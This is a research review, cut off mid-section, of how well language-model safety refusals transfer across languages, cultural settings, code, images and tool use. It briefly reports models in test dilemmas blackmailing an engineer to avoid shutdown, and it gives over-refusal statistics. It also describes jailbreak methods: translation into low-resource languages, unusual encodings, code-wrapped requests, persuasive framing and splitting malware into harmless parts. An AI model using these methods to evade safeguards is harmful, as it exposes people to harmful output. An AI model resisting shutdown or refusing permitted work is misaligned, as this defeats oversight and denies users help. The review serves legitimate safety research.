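# How far the safety behaviour of language models transfers across languages, subject matter and interaction formats

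## What does it mean for safety behaviour to transfer, and why might it fail?

Safety transfer is the extent to which a language model that behaves safely in one setting also behaves safely in another. A setting is the combination of language, subject, input form and interaction format in which a request reaches the model. For example, a model may refuse to help with a fraud when someone asks in English in a chat window. The same request could also be written in Yoruba, come after several exchanges about something else, or go to a model that can send emails and make payments. A model that refuses the first version often fails to refuse the others, even though their purpose is the same, partly because of how developers make these models.

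In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web, and acquires many languages, programming and a good deal of specialist knowledge. Developers then give it safety training, in which they show it good responses to harmful requests, or reward the responses that human or AI raters prefer, until it declines such requests. Researchers call this behaviour refusal. The model may not refuse harmful requests that are unlike those used in safety training.

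Pretraining data are much broader than safety data. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that feeds much pretraining, is 43.42% English, a high-resource language, but only 0.047% Tamil and 0.012% Welsh, both low-resource languages. The models tested in the paper still understood about 45% of written instructions in Tamil and Welsh. Safety data, by contrast, have to be produced on purpose. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes the existing collections as heavily centred on English. It explains that native speakers are expensive and slow to recruit for such sensitive work, experts who probe models for unsafe behaviour rarely cover small languages at scale, and machine translation misses local detail. Language models could write the data instead,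 but they tend to refuse. Safety data have also covered a narrow range of formats. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the environments meant to teach harmlessness were chats without tool calls, which are structured outputs that make outside software act.

### Two causes proposed in 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two causes for failures of safety behaviour, and its explanation has been influential. The study tested 30 jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a harmful request so that the model answers it, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all long since superseded.

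"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls one cause of failure mismatched generalization. A model's capabilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover, so it understands the request but responds without the caution it would show elsewhere. The paper tested two models on 32 harmful requests written in an unusual encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read the encoding, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could read it, and gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests, compared with 3% when the same requests were in plain English. The more capable model was less safe on the encoded requests because it had learned to read the encoding but not to refuse requests written in it.

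The other cause, competing objectives, can make safety behaviour fail even on familiar kinds of input. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For instance, it can surround a harmful request with innocent-looking style rules that leave little room for a refusal. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to a quarter of the requests under one such set of rules, but to none when Wei and colleagues reversed the rules.

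The two problems need different remedies. Broader safety data could in principle fix mismatched generalization, though it would have to cover every new kind of text the model learns to read. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards. Wei and colleagues point out that the method behind GPT-4 penalised the model for diverging from its pretrained version even while it was learning to be safe, which builds a trade-off into the training. They did not expect scale alone to solve either problem. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a less capable filter cannot flag text that it cannot read.

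Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of the models they tested, and they acknowledged that their confirmation of this explanation was indirect. Kutasov and colleagues, who were writing from inside a laboratory, reach a similar view of the misconduct that Claude 4 models showed in some tests with tools. They attribute it largely to gaps in safety training, and hypothesise that where coverage is thin, a model tends to fall back on what pretraining taught it to expect. One sign of this is that misconduct rose when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude.

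The case is less settled for languages. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) distinguishes two possible shortages of training data but tested neither. A model that saw little of a language in pretraining may fail to recognise a harmful request in it, while a model that saw little of it in safety training may recognise the request and still not refuse. Whether a model that answers has missed the harm is partly a question about its internal workings. Neuwinger and colleagues found that translation made one open model, Olmo, easier to attack and another, Llama-3.3-70B, harder, which is difficult to explain if English is simply the best-protected language.

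### A formal definition

Broomfield and colleagues narrowed the problem to cases where a request's structure changes but its meaning stays the same. Let M be a one-to-one pairing between two sets of inputs, such as English requests and their Welsh translations, where paired inputs have the same meaning and are equally harmful. A system is "M-link safe" if a safe response to any input in either set guarantees a safe response to its partner. The researchers call the general problem structural safety generalization, and would consider it solved once a system has this property across every reasonable class of pairings, such as all translations or all ways of dividing a text over the turns of a conversation. Their definition excludes prompts that exploit competing objectives, because these can greatly change the meaning of a request.

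The definition is strict because a single broken pair violates it. It is also purely comparative. A model that gives harmful answers to everything in both languages satisfies it, because there is no safe response for the guarantee to apply to, and so does a model that refuses everything, including harmless requests. Interpreting consistency across settings therefore requires knowing how safe the model is to begin with and how often it refuses harmless requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, objects that the diagnosis is only qualitative. No finite test can establish a guarantee over all inputs, and in practice researchers report rates over a sample of matched requests, which are versions of one request that have the same meaning and differ only in setting.

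### When are two requests the same?

Judging whether safety behaviour transfers requires deciding whether two texts have the same meaning. Broomfield and colleagues acknowledge that there is no universal standard for this. They accept either a clearly specified transformation that reasonably preserves meaning or a high similarity score from a model that compares texts.

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) sets out a workable test for translations, which must keep the action, target, constraints and level of detail of the original request. If the translator softens a request, the model may be right to help with it, and it would be a mistake to count that help as a safety failure. A strict audit of the study's translations into lower-resource languages found that harmful intent survived in 93.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the language.

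Checking whether a translation preserves a prompt's meaning is itself error-prone. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) used a judge model to label each text separately, and 6.7% of the prompts it labelled harmful in English were labelled benign in translation. But the same judge agreed with the datasets' own labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts. When given the original and translation together, it rated the intent or mathematical content as preserved in 99.6% of cases, which suggests that much of the apparent change came from the judge's own inconsistency. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much harder each request was to handle safely in a given language than would be expected from the request and the language separately. Translation quality explained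 about 1% of the variation in these gaps, although severe mistranslations accounted for some of the largest.

Even a faithful translation can change the harm in a request. An insult or a banned organisation that is well known in one country may mean nothing in another. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds that some harms survive translation almost intact while others become distorted or disappear. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark of 1,235 adversarial tasks, addresses this problem by varying the language (English or Korean) separately from the cultural context (American or Korean).

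Transfer from chat to tool use is harder still. In chat, a model refuses by telling the user that something should not happen. With tools, it must also avoid producing an executable action, as *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) points out. The wording of requests also tends to differ between the two settings. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares chat prompts that mention no tools with matching prompts that call for particular tools, so a change in behaviour could come from the tools or from the new phrasing. Rodríguez and colleagues kept the request the same and changed only its context. They started with plain chat, then added instructions that cast the model as an agent, then made the tools visible while still asking for a reply in words, and finally told the model to act. Comparing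 neighbouring steps shows which change weakened the safety behaviour. The scoring method still had to change along the way, from a judge model that reads a reply to a program that looks for a particular tool call.

### Measuring transfer

The most common measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. Researchers report it separately for harmful requests and for harmless ones, where declining counts as over-refusal. Measuring over-refusal requires harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and people disagree about which requests are harmless. When safety experts checked a sample of prompts for Neuwinger and colleagues, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Another measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

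The attack success rate cannot be inferred from the refusal rate, because some replies are neither refusals nor harmful answers. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) found that the small open model Aya-23-8B refused 83 of 100 harmful requests in English and 5 in Somali, but its harmful answers also fell, from 17 to 4. The remaining 91 Somali replies were unclear, meaning incoherent, off topic or in the wrong language. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) had native speakers score comprehension separately from harm, because a model that cannot follow Yoruba may look safe in that language.

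Unlike the previous two rates, the transfer failure rate tracks what happens to individual requests. It measures what share of the harmful requests that a model refused in a reference setting get an unsafe response in another setting. Gupta and colleagues call it "conditioned divergence" and use it to compare chat with tool use.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and in a second language, and each time it either refuses or gives a harmful answer.

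| | Refused in second language | Answered in second language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in English | 75 | 20 | 95 |
| Answered in English | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model refused 95 requests in English but answered 20 of them in the second language, so the transfer failure rate is 20/95, or 21%. The overall refusal rates, 95% and 80%, differ by only 15 points because the model also refused five requests in the second language that it had answered in English. A less cautious model could have identical refusal rates in both languages and still have transfer failures. If it refused 60 requests in each language, but only 40 of them were the same, a third of its English refusals would have failed to carry over.

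Overall rates can hide failures of safety behaviour to transfer, or exaggerate them. Broomfield and colleagues compared single-turn attacks, which consist of one request and one answer, with multi-turn versions of the same text spread over a conversation. Averaged over all models, the success rates were close, at 21.0% and 24.1%. But for Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8.3% worked only in a single turn. In Dahir's data, the change in refusal rate exaggerates the failure. Aya's refusal rate dropped by 78 points, but it gave only 4 harmful answers in Somali, so its transfer failure rate cannot exceed 4 in 83, or about 5%.

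The transfer failure rate also counts some random variation as failure of transfer. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may answer it the next time, even in the same setting. Because the rate starts from refusals, it includes some of these reversals. Zhang and colleagues put each request to each model ten times to reduce this noise, and found that responses were least certain in low-resource languages.

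Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions drawn from these rates rely on measurements that are not comparable. For example, Dahir ran each request once, while Broomfield and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of its runs scored above zero for harm. Under that rule, more runs can raise the success rate but not lower it.

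### Safety without a refusal

All these measures assume a harmful request, but safety behaviour also matters when there isn't one. Someone in a suicidal crisis may ask a model for nothing that it should refuse. A curt refusal would then be a failure, even though it might well count as a success in a refusal rate. The model needs to reply attentively and direct the person to real help, and this behaviour has to transfer to other languages and to the fortieth message of a conversation.

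In other cases the model initiates the harm itself, so there is no request to refuse. Kutasov and colleagues study fictional dilemmas in which a model that works through tools could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, and they count how often it does. The question is still whether safety behaviour learned in training transfers to a new setting. Training on chats had been enough for models that people used mostly for chatting, but it was not enough in these dilemmas.

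## Do models refuse harmful requests less often in languages other than English?

In 2023, models refused harmful requests far less often in other languages than in English. Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating harmful requests into a low-resource language could bypass GPT-4's safeguards. Deng and colleagues published MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, and found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Those models are long obsolete. The gap has almost vanished in some developers' newer models but persists in others', and many models are now least safe in English.

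### The 2023 test on newer models

Researchers at Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute reran MultiJail for *ROK-FORTRESS*, collecting 81,900 responses from 13 models. They counted English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese as high-resource languages and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese as low-resource ones, with Arabic, Korean and Thai in between. Across all models, 24.5% of responses in low-resource languages were unsafe, versus 22.2% in high-resource ones. Individual models differed much more than this average suggests.

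| Model | Unsafe responses in low-resource minus high-resource languages (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

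Llama 3.1, Mistral Large 3 and EXAONE 3.5, a model from the Korean company LG, account for all of the average gap. The other ten models average slightly below zero. Llama 3.1 and EXAONE 3.5 are small models from 2024, although the paper dates its whole panel to 2025 and 2026. Their age and size might explain their gaps, but not that of Mistral Large 3, which is recent and has 675 billion parameters. The paper also places all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within one point of parity, but its figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. Its significance tests are hard to use because they mark Qwen 3's difference of 1.5 points as significant, but not Llama 3.1's difference of 17.4.

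MultiJail dates from 2023 and may no longer reveal gaps in new models. It has been public for three years, and developers may have trained on its prompts, or on similar ones, in the same ten languages. A model that almost never fails can also show only a small gap. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same prompts on a different set of models, Claude models gave unsafe responses only 2.3% to 4.4% of the time across all ten languages. At such low rates, it is hard to tell whether a model is equally safe in every language or the test has become too easy. MultiJail can still detect a large gap, though, since it found one of 17 points in Llama 3.1.

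*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) provides some evidence on how prompts age. It succeeds a 2024 benchmark of requests that company policies or government rules forbid. Language models rewrote the old prompts to make them more realistic, and a judge model scored responses from 0 for full compliance to 1 for refusal. On English prompts, Kimi K2 scored 0.81 on the old set and 0.62 on the new one, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.69 and 0.49, so both looked safer on the old prompts. But the average fall across 14 models was only 0.06, and two models scored slightly higher on the new set. The sets also differ in more than age, since half of the new prompts in the evaluation open with an appeal to authority, added to make refusal less likely.

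### Where gaps persist

The rewritten prompts exist in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese. *AIR-BENCH Live* compares each model's English score with its average over all four languages, which understates the difference because the average includes English. Excluding English from the average makes each gap a third larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from 0.65 in English to about 0.49 in the other three languages, Llama 3 8B from 0.61 to 0.50, and Qwen3-235B from 0.67 to 0.58. Grok 4.3 and Llama 3.3 70B show no difference, while two DeepSeek models are slightly safer outside English. All four languages have plenty of text on the web, so a shortage of text cannot be the only cause of the lower scores.

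GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 in every language, but only because moderation filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The filters protect users in practice, but the scores are not evidence of how the models themselves would respond. The study also did not measure how many harmless requests the filters would block.

Neuwinger and colleagues covered far more languages, testing eight open models in English and 59 others. They derived their requests from 200 entries in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The English requests went through the same automated rewriting as the translated ones, which makes the comparison fairer than using the untouched originals would. The researchers also wrote counterparts that keep a harmful request's phrasing but ask about something harmless.

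| Model | Harmful answers, English | Harmful answers, translated | Harmless requests refused, English | Harmless requests refused, average over languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.2% | 13.7% | 11.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 5.3% | 13.0% | 15.2% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 20.9% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.0% | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
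| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.3% | 1.9% | 33.0% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.2% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 31.8% |

Olmo was far safer than Llama or Gemma in English, but in translation it gave more harmful answers than any other model. Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, also became less safe in translation, although the newer version had a much lower rate of harmful answers in English than the older one. Llama and Gemma gave harmful answers more often in English than in translation.

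These averages hide large differences between languages. Apertus-v1.5-8B gave harmful answers to 0.1% of requests in German and Chinese, but to 11.1% in Hausa and 15.5% in Yoruba. Even GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that almost never fails, did worst in Zulu, Basque and Amharic, at 2% to 3%. The rarity of a language explains only part of the pattern. Llama-3.3-70B failed more often in Yoruba (16.0%) than in Spanish (0.5%), as expected, but it also failed on 14.5% of requests in Japanese. Olmo did much worse in Greek, at 24.4%, than in Amharic, at 7.8%, perhaps because its Amharic is too poor to produce a harmful answer.

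Whether a model is safer in English or in translation can also depend on the prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues ran a second test in 44 languages, based on 500 longer prompts, many of which wrap the request in a role or a story. Gemma had been safer in translation on the HarmBench requests, but on this set its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.8% on the English originals to 3.2% in translation.

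A low average rate of harmful answers may still be poor protection against someone who keeps trying. Each HarmBench request had roughly 870 variants across the languages. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of the translated variants, but at least one variant succeeded for about three quarters of the requests that it refused in their original form. Part of that cumulative figure reflects the hundreds of attempts at each request rather than the change of language.

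### Unsafe, or unable to answer?

The widest gaps in refusal come from Dahir's Somali test of four small models. As described in the previous section, Aya-23-8B mostly stopped refusing without becoming more harmful. The table shows how far this pattern extends to the other three models. Its last column comes from a follow-up test in which a native speaker judged whether each reply to 50 harmless Somali prompts was helpful.

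| Model | Refused in English (of 100) | Refused in Somali | Harmful answers in Somali | Unclear replies in Somali | Helpful replies to harmless Somali prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 12 | 81 | 2% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 32% |

Refusals fell by 40 to 93 percentage points from English to Somali, but harmful answers rose by at most 12 points. Llama and Gemma refused every harmful request in English, so their rates of harmful answers in Somali, 12% and 10%, are also their transfer failure rates. On harmless prompts, Llama and Qwen usually produced text that looked like Somali but almost never stayed on topic. This may explain why so many replies to harmful requests were unclear, since a model that cannot answer an everyday question in a language probably cannot refuse clearly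 in it either.

Dahir then reread the 30 harmful answers in Somali and found that 21 were short assertions, technical text that mixed languages, or badly broken Somali. The other nine were coherent, and all of them came from Gemma, the model that had the best Somali and refused most often. The encoding test by Wei and colleagues had suggested a similar pattern. If a developer improved the other three models' Somali without teaching them to refuse in it, their harmful answers could well increase.

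A model can be safer outside English for reasons other than failing to understand the prompt. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok, which gave unsafe responses most often in English. Only 2.2% of cases contained replies that a second model flagged as failing to understand the prompt. Correcting for these changed the rate of unsafe responses by less than one percentage point, and English remained 6 to 9 points less safe than the low-resource languages. In a manual check of 300 pairs, the English reply gave detailed help while the low-resource reply was a short refusal.

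A model can also look safe in a language because it refuses too much there. Aya refused 34% of the harmless Somali prompts, and *ROK-FORTRESS* found that some models refused harmless requests up to about twice as often in Korean as in English. In Neuwinger and colleagues' data, Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of harmful requests in Dutch, partly because it was too cautious in general. It also refused 27.8% of harmless requests in Dutch, compared with 0.7% in English.

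But the other seven models in that study refused fewer harmless requests on average in other languages than in English. Apertus-v1.5-8B refused 33% of harmless requests in English, 3.1% in Yoruba and none in Hausa, and it gave the most harmful answers in Yoruba and Hausa. It seems to refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often in those two languages. The figures for harmless requests are somewhat uncertain because experts disputed many of the "harmless" labels.

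### Mistakes by judges and translators

Nearly all these studies rely on a judge model, which may be less accurate in some languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* compared many judge models with human labels and found that most agreed with the labels less on Korean responses than on English ones. The three-judge panel that did best in English scored 0.88 out of 1 on English responses and 0.75 on Korean responses to requests set in Korea, by a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms. The study therefore used a panel that did reasonably well in both languages, and checked the direction of its main result against human labels.

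Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as their judge, and it agreed with two human evaluators on 93% and 97% of responses. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised one Grok model's measured rate of unsafe responses by 3.8 points, more than most of the gaps between languages in the MultiJail rerun. A stricter judge would leave those gaps unchanged if it were equally strict in every language, but it may not be.

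Some of the translations in MultiJail are faulty. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and the raters found 40 poor or unintelligible and noticeable problems in another 66. One translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into a request about warming it up. Explaining how to warm up a car is not a safety failure, but prompts like this were among those with the largest apparent gaps between languages.

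Another problem is that some of the English prompts may be harmless. In one, the writer asks how to prevent criminals from using their credit card details. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. Refusing these prompts counts as safe behaviour, even though it may be a mistake.

### Separating the causes with an item response model

The rate of unsafe responses alone does not show whether the model, the prompt or the language is responsible. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. They treated language models as the pupils, harmful prompts as the questions and safe responses as correct answers.

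The simplest form needs two numbers, a model's general robustness θ and a prompt's hardness β. The chance of a safe response is σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If robustness equals hardness, the chance is 50%, and if robustness is greater by 2, the chance is 88%. To handle several languages, the researchers add four more quantities:

- γ is the difficulty of a language, which is the same for all models and prompts.
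- δ is a particular model's extra strength or weakness in that language.
- τ is the extra difficulty of a particular prompt in that language, once the other quantities have explained what they can.
- α is how sharply a prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.

The full formula is:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

English is the reference language, so γ, δ and τ are all zero there. Suppose that α is 1 and that a model with robustness 3 is given a prompt of hardness 1. In English, the chance of a safe response is σ(2), or 88%. If the prompt is translated into Swahili, and Swahili is harder for all models by 0.5, the chance falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If this model is also weaker in Swahili by 0.5, it falls to 73%. If this particular prompt is harder by a further 1 in Swahili, it falls to 50%. An overall success rate would show only the drop from 88% to 50%, while the formula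 shows how much each cause contributes to it.

Different combinations of these numbers can fit the same data. For example, raising γ for Swahili by 1 and lowering τ by 1 for every Swahili prompt would not change any prediction. To choose between them, the researchers picked 40 "anchor" prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and held their τ close to zero. For the other 275, they used a statistical assumption that keeps τ near zero unless the data strongly support a larger value.

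The results therefore depend on the choice of anchors. In simulations that resembled the real data, between 2.5% and 27% of the chosen anchors were prompts whose difficulty changed with the language, depending on how common such prompts were. In the worst simulation, half of all prompts became harder and 60% of the anchors were wrong, which is worse than choosing at random. If translation made many prompts harder, the method could wrongly attribute their difficulty to the language as a whole.

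The researchers fitted the formula to 1.9 million MultiJail responses from 16 models in the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, mostly the smaller or faster versions. Each model ran under up to four settings for how randomly it chooses its words, for a total of 61 configurations.

#### What the analysis found

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Different settings of one model behave alike, so counting each model once, at its standard setting, is more informative. By that count, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the older research.

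This reversal might be an artefact of translation, with prompts written in English losing some of their force in other languages. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely because they saw the reversal again on XSafety, another multilingual dataset, where 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. That group included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations than the group on MultiJail. The reversal is thus not limited to MultiJail, though which models show it depends partly on the prompts. XSafety also relies on translation, so the second test does not fully rule out the artefact.

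Some prompts were harder to handle safely in a given language than expected from their hardness in English and the language's general difficulty. These prompt-specific gaps were most common in the rarest languages, affecting 44% of prompts outside the anchor set in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Large gaps were more frequent for requests about physical things, such as theft and weapons, than for abstract requests about discrimination.

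Translation quality explained very little of this, as the previous section noted. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps between languages, and thought that 12 involved a cultural or conceptual mismatch. Some of these 12 mentioned an American slur or agency that means little elsewhere, and others sounded less threatening in translation. Thirty prompts are too few to establish how much such mismatches matter overall.

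Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the formula could predict responses that were not used to fit it. They measured this by AUC, the chance that the formula ranks a randomly chosen safe response above a randomly chosen unsafe one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. When they withheld an entire language, the formula reached 0.875, while simpler predictors based on each language's average did no better than chance. When they withheld a whole family of models, it reached 0.834, compared with 0.863 for a table of how often each prompt had failed in each language. The formula is useful for separating causes, but a record of past failures predicts the responses of a new developer's models at least as well.

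### Rewriting harms for a local culture

A translated request keeps its original setting, so a Korean translation may still be about an American agency. *ROK-FORTRESS* therefore varies language and setting separately. In its main experiment, 670 tasks mention particular people, places or institutions. Native Korean speakers produced four versions of each, in English or Korean and with American or Korean references. For the Korean setting, they replaced each American reference with a comparable Korean one and kept the harmful purpose. The other 565 tasks have no local setting, so they have only an English and a Korean version.

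Each task has a checklist of up to seven harmful elements, weighted from 1 to 3 by severity. A response's harm score is the weighted share of those elements that it contains. If a checklist has three elements with weights 1, 2 and 3, a response that contains only the first two gets (1 + 2)/6, or 50%. A refusal gets zero.

The researchers expected safeguards designed around American examples to work less well in Korean settings, but found the reverse. On tasks without a local setting, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful responses in Korean, and the average harm score across all the models fell by about 10 points. Moving the scenario to Korea lowered the score by about 4 more points. With English prompts, this change of setting lowered the score for all 14 models. For two Korean models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2, switching to the Korean language made significantly less difference when the scenario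 was already Korean, so the effects of language and setting cannot simply be added together for these models.

Much of the apparent safety in Korean came from how the prompts were written. Red-teamers, who probe models for unsafe behaviour, had refined the English originals through repeated trials on American models. These prompts use role play, emotional appeals and other persuasive framing that may lose its effect in translation. The researchers therefore reduced each task to a short, direct request and counted how often models addressed it at all. Averaged over all 14 models, the drop in compliance in Korean shrank to 0.9 points, but this average combines opposite effects. Five proprietary models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while five open models from outside Korea complied 6.0 points more often. The open models had seemed safer in Korean only because the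 persuasive framing worked less well in that language.

The proprietary models seem more cautious in Korean. Across both groups, models refused about 7 points more often in Korean, and some also became more likely to refuse harmless requests. Refusals don't fully explain the difference in harmfulness, because 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful responses in Korean when the researchers left out all refusals.

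Individual cases show that local references can make a model more or less likely to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 refused a request involving the Somali militant group al-Shabaab, but treated the same kind of request about a Korean criminal network as material for fiction. It also gave a detailed answer to a question about illegal guns in Dallas, but refused when the city was Incheon, citing local law. Models may recognise a threat more easily when it involves a familiar name, and may be more careful when the legal setting is foreign.

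Other studies of Korean have reached the opposite conclusion about cultural adaptation. *ROK-FORTRESS* discusses one of them, the CAGE benchmark, in which culturally adapted prompts led to more successful attacks than direct translations. Language models wrote the CAGE prompts, which cover many kinds of harm, whereas human experts adapted the *ROK-FORTRESS* prompts, which focus on national security and public safety. Both results may be right for the prompts they tested.

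Neuwinger and colleagues made a similar comparison in dozens of languages by replacing general terms in translated requests with local groups, events or institutions. On the HarmBench requests, this lowered the attack success rate for five of seven models. But the rate sometimes rose sharply, as it did for Apertus-v1.5-8B in Hausa, from 11.1% to 38.6%. When the researchers kept the rest of the wording the same, local and general terms led to harmful answers about equally often, but often for different requests. Fewer than half of the requests that succeeded with at least one kind of term succeeded with both.

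## Does refusal carry over to code, images, speech and specialised subjects?

Refusal can also fail in English when the form, task or subject of a request changes. In 2024, several leading models refused harmful requests as typed text but answered them when the text was in an image. Some coding models still refuse requests to explain malicious software far more reliably than requests to write it. Evidence on speech is limited. In professional subjects, developers may have intended a low refusal rate.

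### Code

A harmful request can involve code in two ways. Someone can write a harmful question as code, which changes only its form. Ren and colleagues tested this in *CodeAttack* (2024) and got harmful answers more than 80% of the time from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 models. Someone can also ask for harmful software, which changes the requested output but not the topic. For example, they might ask for a working keylogger, a program that secretly records what a person types, instead of an explanation of how keyloggers work.

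*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) compares how 13 models specialised for coding respond to requests for harmful knowledge and to matched requests for harmful code. The models refused nearly all the knowledge requests but fewer of the code requests, with a gap that ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. These figures are hard to check because they come from the researchers' own unpublished benchmark.

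Such pairs would not meet Broomfield and colleagues' definition of equivalent requests, because a working program can do more harm than an explanation. This difference makes the result more worrying, since these models refuse less often when the output is more dangerous. In *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), the same researchers argue that coding models should refuse malicious requests more reliably than chat assistants do. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) adds that also refusing to explain security topics would hamper teaching, research and defence.

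Many test collections mix requests for code with requests for knowledge. *Code as a Weapon* used five judge models to sort 6,675 prompts from eight public collections into these two kinds, and at least four judges agreed on 95% of the prompts. An earlier, almost entirely different panel had given the same label to 94% of the prompts that both panels saw. In four of the collections, more than 99% of the prompts ask for code, while others contain many requests for knowledge. A model that refuses 95% of requests for knowledge and 50% of requests for code would refuse about 50% of the prompts in a collection that is nearly all code and 73% in one that is half code, even though its behaviour is the same in both.

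*LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) reports how often models from 2024 refused malware requests under 11 kinds of disguise. The average refusal rate was 77% for o1-preview, 61% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 30% for Mistral Large. Claude's rate ranged from 18% to 96% depending on the disguise. The figures show that refusal was fragile, but they do not isolate the effect of asking for code.

More recent figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card, the safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The table compares Anthropic's general test of harmful requests with a test of malicious, permitted and harmless requests to Claude Code, its coding agent.

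| Model | General test: replies that gave no harmful help | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted security requests assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 94.7% | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.1% | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 96.9% |

The coding figures are 4 to 13 points lower than the general ones, but the two tests use different requests. The general test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages and counts a reply as safe if it gives no harmful help, whether or not the model refuses. The coding test counts refusals and also gives the model tools. It has only 61 malicious prompts, each run ten times, so the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 amounts to about four prompts. Anthropic ran both tests without the classifiers that screen requests in its products.

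Newer models do not improve on every measure. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests it should have helped with.

Refusal is also less useful when someone can divide a harmful program into harmless parts. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working attacks from Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. In ten sessions, testers obtained pieces of material that were each defensive or educational, which Anthropic's policy allows. Four of these sessions led to a working attack, but each time a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the real goal.

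### Images

Broomfield and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of text and images by presenting the same 500 harmful instructions, word for word, as typed text, as words in one picture, and as words spread over several pictures. The table shows attack success rates in English for the plainest version of each.

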